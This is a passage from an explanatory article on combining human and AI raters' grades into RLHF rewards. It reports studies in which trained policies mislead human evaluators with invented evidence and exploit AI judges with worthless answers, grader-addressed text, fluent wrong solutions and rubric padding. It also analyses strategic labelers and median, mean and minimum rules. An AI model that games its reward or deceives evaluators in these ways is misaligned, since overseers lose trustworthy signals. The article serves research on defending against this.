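After training, evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the responses, but the policies were hardly more often correct. In the first row, the evaluators did worse than chance. They used their full three minutes on the stories and spent slightly longer on the programs than before, so they weren't simply making less effort.

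The trained policies argued for wrong answers more consistently and invented more convincing evidence, including statistics. Their programs were harder to read but passed the tests that evaluators wrote. In one case, only the trained policy's program passed all the evaluator's tests, even though it passed 27 per cent of the benchmark's tests and the untrained policy's program passed 58 per cent. When Wen and colleagues trained policies on actual correctness instead, their wrong answers misled people far less often.

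The last column matters most for the choice of aggregation rule. The researchers calculated it to check whether a few unusually gullible evaluators were responsible, and found that most evaluators had become worse. The increase was statistically significant in all three settings, but only barely in programming (p = 0.049), which had ten evaluators.

A majority vote, which is the median of yes-or-no grades, would have made things worse on the stories. If five evaluators judge independently and each accepts a wrong answer 41 per cent of the time, the majority accepts it 33 per cent of the time. If each accepts it 65.1 per cent of the time, the majority accepts it 77 per cent of the time. In the programming task, a majority of five would have cut the acceptance of wrong programs from 30 to 16 per cent before training, but only from 48 to 46 per cent afterwards.

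Requiring all five evaluators to approve an answer would stop most wrong answers. But if each evaluator approved correct answers 80 per cent of the time, this rule would also reject two-thirds of the correct ones.

### Was the training realistic?

The training setup in this study may have encouraged misleading answers unusually strongly. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (Carroll also worked on the simulated-user study) report that the training code cut the stories so short that 86 to 88 per cent of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question, as judged by GPT-4o. The policy therefore usually couldn't learn to answer correctly. The reward models did not see the story at all, so they could only reward arguments for sounding right.

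Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena type of reward model. They used a newer policy model that could read the full story, and gave the story to both the policy and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed around 50 per cent.

They attribute the original pattern, in which the reward rose while accuracy fell, entirely to the missing text, but their own results don't support this. When they removed the text again and kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but the original pattern did not return. Something else they had changed, perhaps the model, must have mattered too.

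Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluations or retrain the policies in the other two settings. For programming, the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues would still be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

The original researchers defend their design in a reply included in the version of the critique on LessWrong, an online forum. They say that training software commonly cuts long texts short, and that they deliberately withheld the story from the reward model because real raters don't have time to check long documents.

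The critique weakens the claim that ordinary training produces such policies, but not the finding that most evaluators made more mistakes when they read these policies' responses. Chandna and colleagues also accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in commercial systems trained on user feedback. They doubt how far this applies to training on annotators' grades.

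### Errors that raters share

Wen and colleagues' evaluators all had very little time. Paid annotators often share other working conditions, such as their employer, instructions and schedule. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful conditions could shift many annotators' judgements in the same direction. For example, people who have spent hours reading about abuse or self-harm may start to prefer responses that offer immediate comfort. They present this as a hypothesis, without new data. Most of the public evidence of strain among such workers comes from content moderation, and little of it concerns people who compare responses.

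They calculate how a temporary shift in annotators' state would affect the reward. If annotators make a fraction f of their choices in the altered state, and that state raises the probability of choosing the comforting response by δ, the overall probability rises by fδ. With f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, an even split becomes 53 to 47, and the reward model scores the comforting response 0.12 higher. With β = 0.05, training multiplies that response's odds by about 11. Adding annotators who work under the same conditions would not reduce the 0.12 difference.

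In this example, only a minority of the choices are affected, but excluding a minority of annotators may not remove them, because the same annotator may judge normally in the morning and differently after a distressing afternoon. A developer would have to find the affected hours, which requires records of what annotators had been reading and for how long. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say that such records are usually unavailable to outside researchers.

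Shared conditions also make a large workforce less informative than its size suggests. If annotators work in clusters of n and choices within a cluster have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of independent annotators is the total divided by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. With clusters of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, a thousand annotators are equivalent to about 48 independent ones. This figure is only illustrative, because nobody has measured the correlation among RLHF annotators. Agreement between annotators is no safeguard, because people whose judgements have shifted together still agree. A rule such as HelpSteer2's, which keeps the three scores in closest agreement, would keep the shifted scores whenever they outnumbered the others.

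The same correlation makes a median less robust. Suppose each of five annotators on a panel has a 20 per cent chance of being in the altered state. If the chances are independent, a majority is affected on about 6 per cent of panels. If all five work the same shift and enter the state together, a majority is affected on 20 per cent of panels, and the median is no better than a single annotator's grade.

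## Panels of AI judges used as the reward

AI judges don't get tired or distressed, but they make other mistakes. Some will mark a mathematical answer as correct when it is a single punctuation mark or merely claims to be right. A policy starts training without information about these mistakes, so training can reinforce such an answer only if the policy happens to write one and the judge accepts it.

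### How a policy finds a judge's weakness

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, use this to predict which weakness a policy will exploit first. They call the predictor *exposure*:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times \text{FPR}$$

N is the number of responses in each training step, and p is the share of the starting policy's responses that follow a given worthless pattern. FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of problems on which the judge accepts that pattern as correct. With 256 responses per step, a pattern that the policy writes 2 per cent of the time and the judge accepts 60 per cent of the time has an exposure of about 3.1 rewarded responses per step. A pattern that the policy writes 0.5 per cent of the time and the judge accepts 90 per cent of the time has an exposure of about 1.2.

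To test this, the researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. A single judge, which could see the correct answer, supplied the reward. The researchers tracked 14 kinds of worthless answer, from stray symbols to text written to look like an instruction to the grader. On its own, the policy wrote these only 19 times in 174,760 responses, so the researchers first fine-tuned it on examples that included them. Each kind made up 0.3, 1.2 or 4 per cent of the examples, and the researchers made three starting policies, rotating these shares among the kinds.

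The 36 main runs used seven judges and included three control runs without planted answers. The policy learned to exploit the judge in 12 of the 36 runs. The first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, the highest false-positive rate in six, and the highest frequency in the policy's own responses in two. The policy did not learn to exploit any pattern with an exposure below 1.92 within the 300 training steps.

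A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers was a poor guide to whether the policy would exploit it. One judge was a version of another, fine-tuned to check mathematics. It was more accurate than the original (97.9 against 93.3 per cent), but on hard problems the policy exploited it in all three runs and exploited the original in only one. The fine-tuned judge accepted a single punctuation mark as an answer on 63 per cent of problems, compared with 13 per cent for the original.

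The planted answers made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, which is far from normal practice. In six further runs, Lyu and colleagues planted only two patterns, which together made up 3 to 3.8 per cent of the examples. In every run, exposure again predicted which pattern the policy exploited first. It doesn't predict what happens later, because in several runs a second pattern that the judge accepted more often overtook the first. All the runs used one small policy and known patterns, so a larger policy might find weaknesses that nobody had thought to measure.

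### Why hard prompts make exploitation easier

In the main runs, the policy exploited the judges only on hard problems, which the starting policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts, and never on easy ones, which it had solved five to seven times. The likely reason is *group normalisation*, a step in the training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The policy writes eight answers to each problem. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This gives the answer's *advantage*, which determines how strongly training reinforces it.

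If the judge accepts a fraction q of the eight answers, each accepted answer has an advantage of

$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

The advantage is 2.47 for the only accepted answer in a group, 0.94 if the judge accepts four, and 0.35 if it accepts seven. A worthless answer to an easy problem is usually grouped with several correct ones, so it gains little. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted 19 to 23 per cent of answers to hard problems and 61 to 67 per cent of answers to easy ones. An accepted worthless answer therefore had about 2.6 times as much advantage on hard problems as on easy ones. The hard and easy problems also differed in source, so difficulty may not explain the whole effect.

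### One fooled judge out of five

Suppose five judges grade every answer and only one accepts a particular worthless answer. The reward is 0.2 with the mean and 0 with the median. The mean gives the answer a fifth of the reward it would earn if all five judges accepted it, but group normalisation can undo the resulting reduction in incentive.

If the other seven answers get 0 from every judge, the group's average reward is 0.025 and its standard deviation is 0.0707. The worthless answer's advantage is (0.2 − 0.025)/0.0707, or 2.47. It would be the same if all five judges had accepted the answer, because multiplying every reward in a group by the same factor also multiplies the standard deviation by that factor, which leaves the advantages unchanged. If the reward were the median grade, all eight rewards would be 0 and the group would have no effect on training.

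Including correct answers in the group restores some of the protection. The table shows the worthless answer's advantage, assuming every judge accepts correct answers and rejects all other wrong ones. These figures and the other panel calculations in this part are illustrations, not results from Lyu and colleagues.

| Correct answers in the group of eight | One judge, fooled | Mean of five judges, one fooled | Median of five judges, one fooled |
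|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.47 | 2.47 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.62 | 0.14 | −0.35 |
| 2 | 1.21 | −0.17 | −0.54 |
| 4 | 0.72 | −0.63 | −0.94 |

The starting policy solved about one in six of Lyu and colleagues' hard problems per attempt. If each of the other seven answers has that chance of being correct, the worthless answer has an average advantage of about 1.7 when the only judge is fooled. When one judge in a panel of five is fooled, the advantage is about 0.7 if the reward is the mean grade and −0.3 if it is the median. Taking the mean cuts the worthless answer's grade by 80 per cent but its advantage by only roughly 60 per cent, and training still reinforces it.

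A developer who wants to keep using the mean can normalise each judge's grades separately and then average the resulting advantages. In a group with no correct answers, the worthless answer gets an advantage of 2.47 from the fooled judge and 0 from each of the other four, for an average of 0.49. The developer can also leave out the division by the standard deviation, as one variant of GRPO does. The advantage is then 0.175 with one fooled judge out of five and 0.875 with all five fooled, so one fooled judge still produces only a fifth of the advantage that five would.

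A mean also rewards any pattern that even one judge on the panel accepts, so five judges with different weaknesses give the policy five exploitable patterns it could discover. A median rewards only patterns that at least three of the five accept.

Real judges, however, often share weaknesses. Lyu and colleagues measured how often each judge accepted the single punctuation mark. For five of their judges, the rates were 85, 69, 63, 13 and at most 0.4 per cent. If these five formed a panel and erred independently, a majority would accept the mark on about 43 per cent of problems, and the panel's mean grade would average 0.46. Using the median grade instead of the mean would therefore hardly reduce the mark's average reward.

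Using the lowest grade as the reward would almost eliminate it, because one of the five judges nearly always rejects the mark. As with the human evaluators, requiring every judge to approve means rejecting more correct answers. If each judge independently rejected 5 per cent of correct answers, the panel would reject 23 per cent of them.

Choosing newer or larger judges isn't a reliable solution either. The judge with the 85 per cent rate was a 2026 model with 35 billion parameters, and it accepted almost none of the other patterns. Another 2026 model, with 27 billion parameters, accepted each of the 14 patterns on at most 1.5 per cent of problems. A developer has to test each judge to find such differences, and can then add a rule that rejects known patterns before any judge sees them.

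### Fluent answers that are wrong

A fluent solution with a mistake in the last line is harder to filter out with a rule than stray punctuation. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics, using judges that saw the problem and the solution but not the correct answer. A judge accepted one solution whose only error was the final addition, which gave 5 + 8 + 28 as 31.

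Wang tested 12 combinations of policy and judge. The share of answers that the judge accepted rose in all 11 where Wang recorded it, but average accuracy on new problems never rose by more than four percentage points. When the smaller policy trained against a judge with 3 billion parameters, that share rose from 57 to 91 per cent while accuracy fell from 33 to 25 per cent. Rewarding correct answers directly raised the larger policy's accuracy by about five points but did not detectably improve the smaller one's. Training against judges can therefore account for the lack of improvement only in the larger policy.

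Wang asked whether the speed and extent of this exploitation depend on the judge's own ability or on how much more capable it is than the policy. Judges that could better tell right answers from wrong ones before training accepted a smaller share of wrong answers by the end (rank correlation −0.69, uncertainty interval −0.94 to −0.14). In a comparison planned in advance, the policy fooled its judge 3.5 times sooner in the pair with the larger ability gap, although a larger gap should have offered more protection. But Wang couldn't formally separate the two explanations with only 12 judge-policy pairs, because the same judges and policies appeared in more than one pair.

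Size alone was again a poor guide to how easily a judge could be fooled. Late in training, the smaller policy's wrong answers were tested on three judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters, each from a different model family. On a scale where 0 means the judge was fooled no more often than before training and 1 means it was fooled every time, the scores were 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85. If those three judges formed a panel, a policy could win a majority by fooling the two weaker ones, without learning to fool the third.

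### The geometric median

An earlier method called PoLL (Panel of LLM Evaluators) takes the mean of the judges' scores. *ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) proposes using the *geometric median* instead. When each judge gives a response several scores, such as one for helpfulness and one for correctness, those scores are the coordinates of a point. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the judges' points. With a single score per judge, it is the ordinary median.

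The algorithm starts with the mean as its estimate and gives each judge a weight of 1 divided by its distance from that estimate. It then takes the weighted mean as the new estimate and repeats these steps until the estimate stops changing. Judges far from the others end up with little weight.

Suppose a response deserves 2.5 on both of two scales. Two honest judges give it (2, 2) and (3, 3), and a corrupted one gives it (0, 5). The mean is (1.67, 3.33), an error of 1.18. Taking the median on each scale separately gives (2, 3), an error of 0.71. The geometric median is about (2.21, 2.79), an error of 0.41. This example, which is not from their paper, shows why Acharya and colleagues prefer the geometric median when a judge gives scores that are plausible separately but odd in combination.

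They collected scores from 13 open models, with between 4 and 675 billion parameters, on three sets of graded responses, including HelpSteer2. They then compared the aggregation rules on panels of three judges. To imitate failures, they replaced up to half of the individual judges' ratings with one of four kinds of corrupted scores:

- all zeros, as when software cannot read a judge's output
- the reverse of the correct scores
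- the lowest or highest score on each scale, chosen at random
- values drawn from a distribution centred far outside the scale

When random extremes corrupted 30 per cent of cases, a panel totalling 38 billion parameters had a typical error on HelpSteer2 of 1.18 points using the geometric median and about 1.45 using the mean. The 675-billion-parameter model alone had an error of 1.55 at the same rate of corruption. Without corruption, the geometric median was at most 6.4 per cent less accurate than the mean. The mean was slightly better when the added errors were ordinary noise rather than biased.

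Acharya and colleagues call the difference between the two rules negligible for zeros and reversed scores. It is up to 0.3 points either way, which is about the size of the 0.27-point gain on random extremes. At a corruption rate of 30 per cent, at least two judges on a panel of three fail about 22 per cent of the time, assuming independent failures. If the failing judges all give zeros, the geometric median is also zero. Errors that a policy causes may well agree in the same way, because a response that fools two judges will tend to get high scores from both.

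### Can one judge move the mean without limit?

Acharya and colleagues also prove that the mean has "unbounded bias" if any judge is ever corrupted, however large the panel. The proof assumes that a corrupted score can be arbitrarily far from the truth, which is also why the mean has a breakdown point of zero. But on a scale from 0 to 4, corrupting 10 per cent of all scores can shift the expected mean by at most 0.4 points.

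The largest measured gains depend on the same assumption. When the scores included values far outside the scale, the mean's error was up to 540 times that of the geometric median. A simple range check would reject nearly all of these values. A few real scores in the data also fell outside the range, so the check is worth having, but it can be added without changing the aggregation rule.

Bounded errors can still matter, because a shift of 0.4 points can reverse the order of two similar responses. Acharya and colleagues tested only how accurately panels scored a fixed set of responses. No policy was searching for responses that several judges would overrate, so their results don't show how robust the geometric median would be as a training reward.

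Differences in strictness between judges also affect some rules more than others. On one dataset, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored truthfulness 0.80 points below the reference on average, while a small Gemma model scored it 0.52 points above. If the reward is the mean score, a constant difference like this cancels out when GRPO subtracts the group's average. With the minimum, the stricter judge's score would usually be the grade, which is the same problem that Eisenstein and colleagues corrected for in reward models.

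### How many judges a panel is worth

The earlier formula for annotators who work in clusters also applies to judges who tend to make the same mistakes. If the correlation between any two judges' errors is γ, a panel is equivalent to a number of independent judges that approaches 1/γ as the panel grows, so adding judges eventually helps very little.

Acharya and colleagues consider correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 typical and conclude that panels stop improving at about two or three judges. The average correlations between their judges' scores were 0.49 on two datasets and 0.71 on the third. At those correlations, a panel of any size is equivalent to at most about 2 and 1.4 independent judges, respectively.

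These correlations probably make panels look worse than they are. The formula requires correlations between errors, but the team measured correlations between scores. Two perfect judges would still have perfectly correlated scores, because both would recognise good responses. The team also measured whether two judges tended to be near the reference score on the same responses, which is closer to what the formula requires. This correlation was between 0.45 and 0.53, so a panel of three is equivalent to about 1.5 independent judges, and no panel is equivalent to much more than two.

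Even that figure comes from responses that nobody had optimised against the judges. A policy in training could move towards whatever errors most of the judges share, as happened with the reward-model ensembles.

### Training with one biased judge

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies on a reward that closely resembles a panel with one corruptible member. One judge scored answers using a *rubric*, a list of criteria for a good answer to a particular prompt. A second judge checked only for one irrelevant feature (certain words, a blessing, self-praise or a particular format). The reward was J + 0.5b, where J is the first judge's score and b is 1 when the feature is present and 0 otherwise.

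The researchers don't describe this as a panel, but it is equivalent to one. If two honest judges both give J and a third gives b, their mean is

$$\frac{J+J+b}{3} = \frac{2}{3}\,(J+0.5\,b)$$

The team trained with GRPO, whose normalisation removes the factor of two-thirds. The median of J, J and b is always J, so the control runs, which left out the biased judge, show how training on the median would have gone.

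The policy, a model with 4 billion parameters, learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight settings tested. In these runs, the total reward kept rising while J levelled off or fell. The next table gives the policies' scores on a benchmark for their training task.

| Feature that the biased judge rewards | Instruction following | Health questions |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.7 | 42.8 |
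| None (equivalent to the median) | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Certain words | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| Particular format | 27.3 | not exploited |
| Blessing | not exploited | 43.2 |
| Self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |

All six exploited rewards led to lower scores than the control, and four of the policies did worse than before training. One biased judge out of three was enough to make training under the mean harmful, in settings where that judge would have had no effect on the median. The setup favours the median more than a real panel would, because the two honest judges always agree exactly and the team added no weaknesses to them.

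Taking the minimum would have failed differently. If J lies between 0 and 1, the minimum is J when the feature is present and 0 when it isn't. The policy would have had to praise itself to earn anything, although better answers would still have earned more. A minimum protects against a judge that is too generous, but it also makes the policy satisfy any one judge's strange requirement.

Exploitation began between step 68 and step 478. It began sooner when the irrelevant feature tended to appear in good answers early in training, presumably because training reinforced the feature along with the answers. This pattern held within both tasks, but each had only three exploited biases. Wang and colleagues suspect that the policy did not exploit the other two biases because it rarely produced the corresponding features on the relevant task, which fits Lyu and colleagues' account of exposure.

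### A weak judge against a unanimous panel

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied biases that the judges already had in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained policies on medical and science questions. Either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B) decided which rubric criteria each answer met, and the reward was the weight of those criteria as a share of the rubric's total. A panel of three more capable models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, also checked the answers during training but did not affect the reward.

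The researchers looked at criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the previous check, and counted a credit as wrong only if all three panel members rejected it. With the weak judge, the share of wrong credits rose from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15 and 28 per cent, with no upward trend. On a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its improvement, while the policy trained with the stronger judge kept improving.

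If this panel had supplied the reward, these wrongly credited answers would have earned nothing under the mean, the median or the minimum, because all three members rejected them. The policy might then have found answers that fooled the panel instead. The study can't show whether it would have, because it used the panel only to evaluate answers.

There are signs that judges of different strength have similar weaknesses. The weak judge gave about seven times as many wrong credits as the strong one, but the mix of errors was nearly the same:

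- In 36 per cent of cases, the answer met only part of a criterion.
- In 35 per cent, the judge credited something that the answer had merely implied or left out.
- In 29 per cent, the answer covered a related topic but not the required point.

GPT-5.4 described each error before the team grouped them, and two judges can make the same type of error on different answers. The similarity between the judges' errors therefore doesn't prove that one answer would fool both, but it is a reason not to assume that a panel of different models will have unrelated weaknesses.

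### Partial credit and all-or-nothing scores

Adding up credits across a rubric's criteria has the same drawback as averaging judges. Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria, and a judge wrongly marks a worthless answer as meeting one of them. The answer scores 0.1, and if the other seven answers in its group score 0, its advantage after group normalisation is again 2.47. An all-or-nothing score, which takes the minimum over the criteria instead of the mean, would give 1 to an answer that met all ten and 0 to any other.

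Suppose an answer is graded on ten criteria, and the judge wrongly credits each unmet criterion 30 per cent of the time, independently. An answer that meets none of them has a 97 per cent chance of earning some reward under additive scoring, but about six chances in a million under all-or-nothing scoring. The drawback of all-or-nothing scoring is that an answer meeting nine of the ten criteria also earns nothing. On hard prompts, where no answer meets every criterion, the policy would have nothing to learn from.

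In about a third of the wrong credits in Mahmoud and colleagues' results, the criterion required two things and the judge accepted an answer with only one, despite instructions to check every part. This suggests that a developer who wants an all-or-nothing score should ask the judge about each requirement separately and combine the verdicts with a formula.

Neither kind of score helps when the rubric leaves something out. The team asked the three panel members to compare the medical policy trained with the stronger judge against the original model. The judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8 per cent of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4 per cent without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's answers scored 1.07 points higher than the original's for completeness, but 0.85 points lower for accuracy and 2.91 points lower for conciseness.

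In the rubrics the team analysed, about 90 per cent of the weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9 per cent depended on it being correct or leaving something out. Longer answers with more claims therefore tended to score well. All three judges showed the same shift when they stopped using the rubric, so the bias was shared. A different aggregation rule or more judges with the same rubric would not have removed it.

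## Raters who misreport on purpose, and the median as a defence

A lonely user won over by flattery, or an evaluator fooled by a fluent wrong answer, gives a high grade sincerely. Other raters may deliberately misreport their opinions to steer the policy. For example, a labeler who wants a chatbot to share their politics could mark down good answers that lean the other way. According to the survey *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), annotators become strategic once they understand the aggregation rule.

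The motive matters because liars respond to incentives. A developer can choose a rule under which raters gain nothing by lying, but this doesn't help with corruptible raters, who already report what they think. A rule that limits how far any one rater can move the reward helps against both, because it works whatever the reason for a wrong grade.

### Three labelers on a line

Suppose three labelers disagree about how cautious a chatbot should be, on a scale from 0 to 10. They want 3, 5 and 7, and each is less happy the further the result is from their own number. If the developer uses the mean, honest reports give 5, but the third labeler can raise this to 6 by reporting 10. If the developer uses the median, honest reports also give 5, but the third labeler can't raise it. Any report above 5 leaves the median at 5, and any report below 5 moves it further from 7.

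A rule is *strategyproof* if no rater can ever gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) describes such a rule as a menu. The other raters' reports determine which results a rater can get, and the rule picks the one that rater likes best. If the others report 3 and 5, the third rater can move the median anywhere between 3 and 5, and reporting an honest 7 gets them 5, the closest they can get to 7. They can move the mean anywhere between 2.67 and 6, but an honest 7 gets them only 5, so they gain by reporting a higher grade.

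A corrupted labeler can still move the median. If flattery pushes the second labeler's grade from 5 to 10, the median rises to 7. Without the flattery, the second labeler had no reason to lie and report 10, because the median was already the grade they wanted. Strategyproofness only removes the incentive to lie, so it doesn't protect against flattery, but the median still stays between the grades the two unaffected labelers want.

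### How one liar can mislead existing methods

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies labelers who care about d measurable features of a response, such as detail or humour. Each labeler gives every feature a weight, and a response's value to that labeler is the weighted sum of its features, which makes the reward *linear*. The developer knows the features but not the weights, and wants the policy with the highest average value to the labelers. With a fixed number of labelers, this is also the policy with the highest total value.

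Labelers reveal their weights only by comparing responses, and their choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. They can exaggerate by choosing more consistently than their real preferences warrant. For example, a labeler who picks a response 88 per cent of the time instead of 73 is in effect claiming that it beats the alternative by two points instead of one.

One of the paper's examples has two labelers and two features, say detail and humour. The first labeler values only detail and the second only humour, both at one point per unit. Response A has half a unit of each feature, and response B has three quarters of a unit of detail and no humour. If both labelers report honestly, A is worth 0.5 to each and wins by a total of 1 to 0.75. Suppose the first labeler pretends to dislike humour as much as they like detail. Their reported score for A drops to 0, so A's total falls to 0.5 and B wins.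 The first labeler now gets 0.75 instead of 0.5, and the second gets nothing.

Some methods maximise value for the worst-off labeler instead of total value. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that the same lie can also work against these methods, because it makes the liar look like the labeler whom response A serves worst.

A single liar can also do far more damage. Suppose ten labelers value accuracy at 0.1 points per unit, an eleventh values only humour, at one point per unit, and nobody cares about emoji. Response A has almost one unit of accuracy. Response B has 0.01 units of humour and slightly more emoji than A has accuracy. If the eleventh labeler claims to value only emoji, at one point per unit, B narrowly wins. The labelers' true total value falls from almost 1 to 0.01, and the liar gains just 0.01. Kleine Buening and colleagues use this construction to prove that one strategic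 labeler can make the resulting policy almost arbitrarily bad.

This worst case depends on honest labelers who care very little. The method limits the weight anyone can claim, and here the ten honest labelers' combined weight is no more than that limit. If each of them valued accuracy at one point per unit, they would outweigh the liar by about ten to one. The median prevents the problem in both cases, because the ten honest labelers give emoji a weight of zero.

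### The price of strategyproofness

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that, with k labelers, any strategyproof method can do k times worse than the best policy. Their proof treats preference training as an election in which each possible response is a candidate and the labelers' weights can express any ranking of the candidates. A strategyproof training method would therefore also be a strategyproof voting rule.

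A 1970s theorem by Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite shows that if a deterministic voting rule is strategyproof and at least three candidates can win, it must always follow one particular voter. Adding chance helps very little, because a strategyproof random rule has to be a mixture of rules that each follow one voter and rules that each choose between two fixed candidates.

Suppose ten labelers each have a different favourite response, worth 1 to them and almost nothing to anyone else. They all have the same second choice, worth 0.99 to each of them, or 9.9 in total. A rule that follows one labeler, whether fixed or drawn at random, picks that labeler's favourite, for a total of about 1. More comparisons wouldn't help, because the rule would make the same choice even given everyone's exact weights.

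The theorem that strategyproof methods perform k times worse is about the worst case, although the paper's abstract says that they "must" do so. If all ten labelers had the same favourite, for example, following any one of them would be ideal.

The restriction disappears if the policy always chooses between just two responses. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that letting labelers vote separately on each choice is then strategyproof when their rewards are linear. Votes don't record how strongly a labeler prefers a response, so labelers can't exaggerate their preferences. The drawback, as with reward models trained on comparisons, is that six mild preferences beat four strong ones.

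### The Pessimistic Median of MLEs

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid the impossibility result by assuming that the policy can adjust each feature independently of the others. (Formally, the average feature values that policies can achieve form a box.) The best policy then maximises every feature whose combined weight is positive and minimises every feature whose combined weight is negative. If the combined weight is the median of the labelers' weights, a labeler who likes humour has no reason to lie about it. Their honest weight is already positive, so exaggerating it cannot turn a negative median positive.

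Without that assumption, labelers can manipulate even a median. Suppose the policy has to choose between a detailed response and a brief one, and three labelers value them as follows.

| Labeler | Detailed response | Brief response |
|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 4 |
| Second | 9 | 8 |
| Third | 2 | 7 |
| Median | 5 | 7 |

The brief response wins, and it also has the higher total, 19 to 16. But if the first labeler claims to value the detailed response at 9, the detailed response's median rises to 9 and it wins instead. This example isn't from the paper, but the problem is probably common, since real responses often have to trade one quality against another.

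The method's name refers to *maximum-likelihood estimates* (MLEs), the weights that make a labeler's choices as probable as possible. It has five steps:

1. Estimate each labeler's weights separately from that labeler's n comparisons.
2. Around each estimate, draw a region that very probably contains the weights the labeler reported.
3. Pick one set of weights from every labeler's region, and take the median for each feature. Repeat this for every possible combination of picks.
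4. Score each policy by its value under whichever of these medians is worst for it.
5. Choose the policy with the highest score.

The fourth step is the pessimistic one. It discourages policies that look good only because the developer has little data about them.

If labelers could simply state their weights, the method would be exactly strategyproof. Because the developer has to estimate them, an error can give a median the wrong sign, and a labeler may gain a little by exaggerating to prevent this. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gain from lying is at most

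$$C\,\kappa\,\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}}$$

where C is a constant. The coefficient κ measures *coverage*, and it is larger the less a labeler's comparisons reveal about the policies that training might produce. If a labeler never compared responses that differed in humour, their data say nothing about how they value it, and the bound is useless. Good data about the best policy aren't enough, because a lie could lead to some other policy. When coverage is good, collecting four times as many comparisons from each labeler halves the bound.

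If all labelers are honest, the average value falls short of the best possible by at most

$$C\sqrt{\frac{d\log(k/\delta)}{k}} \;+\; C\,k\,\kappa^{*}\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here κ\* concerns only how well the data cover the best policy. The second term grows with the number of labelers. If that number doubles, each labeler would need to make about four times as many comparisons to keep this term constant, or eight times as many in total.

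Meeting these requirements takes far more data than developers usually collect. The small scoring heads described earlier, which shared one frozen model, had 2,048 weights each, so d = 2,048. Reducing the square root of d/n to 0.1 would then take about 200,000 comparisons per labeler, many more than users provide by occasionally pressing thumbs-up.

The first term has a different problem. According to its proof, the median of the labelers' weights approaches their mean as the number of labelers grows. That is true if opinions are symmetrical around the average, but not if they are skewed. Suppose 70 per cent of labelers value humour at +1 and 30 per cent at −3. The mean is −0.2, so the best policy has no humour. The median is +1 however many labelers there are, so the method would choose as much humour as possible. Like trimming, taking the median can override a truthful minority, even when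 a response harms them badly.

The median of separate estimates also protects against corruptible raters, as it did against the 20 in the earlier example who disliked seeing a user contradicted. But the theorems apply to a set of responses fixed before training. If the policy keeps producing new responses and learns to corrupt more than half of the raters, their estimates will shift the median too.

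### Labelers who want influence

The median performs much worse in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Hao and Duan, 2024). In that paper, labelers grade over many rounds, each reporting a probability that one response is better than another. After each round, the developer learns from customers' experience which response was better.

These labelers don't care what the policy does. They want their own report to count, which happens only if it becomes the median. If everyone else reports 0.3, a labeler who believes 0.8 has no influence by reporting 0.8, but has the same chance as everyone else of being chosen by reporting 0.3. Everyone reporting the same number is therefore an equilibrium, even if nobody believes that number. The proof shows only that labelers would have no reason to leave such an equilibrium, and doesn't establish that they would ever reach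 it. The labeler who wanted a caution level of 7 had no such motive to match the others, because they cared about the result and not about whose report produced it.

Hao and Duan also judge the median by its *regret*, which is the total squared error of the combined report over all rounds minus that of the best single labeler. Suppose one labeler is always right, but the truth is 1 and the median report is 0.2 in every round. Each round adds 0.8², or 0.64, so regret reaches 64 after 100 rounds and keeps growing at the same rate. The regret of a mean can grow in the same way.

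In a follow-up, *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026), the same researchers acknowledge the classic result that taking the median gives people no reason to lie when they want an outcome near their own ideal, but add that regret can still grow steadily even if everyone is honest. The median can ignore the one accurate labeler, which is clearly a mistake when the question is whether a road is congested. In Kleine Buening and colleagues' setting, labelers want different things and none is more correct than another, so there is no best labeler to find.

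### Weighting labelers by their record

Hao and Duan's alternative is a weighted mean. Every labeler starts with a weight of 1, and after each round the developer updates it:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w\,(1 - \eta \times \text{average squared error})$$

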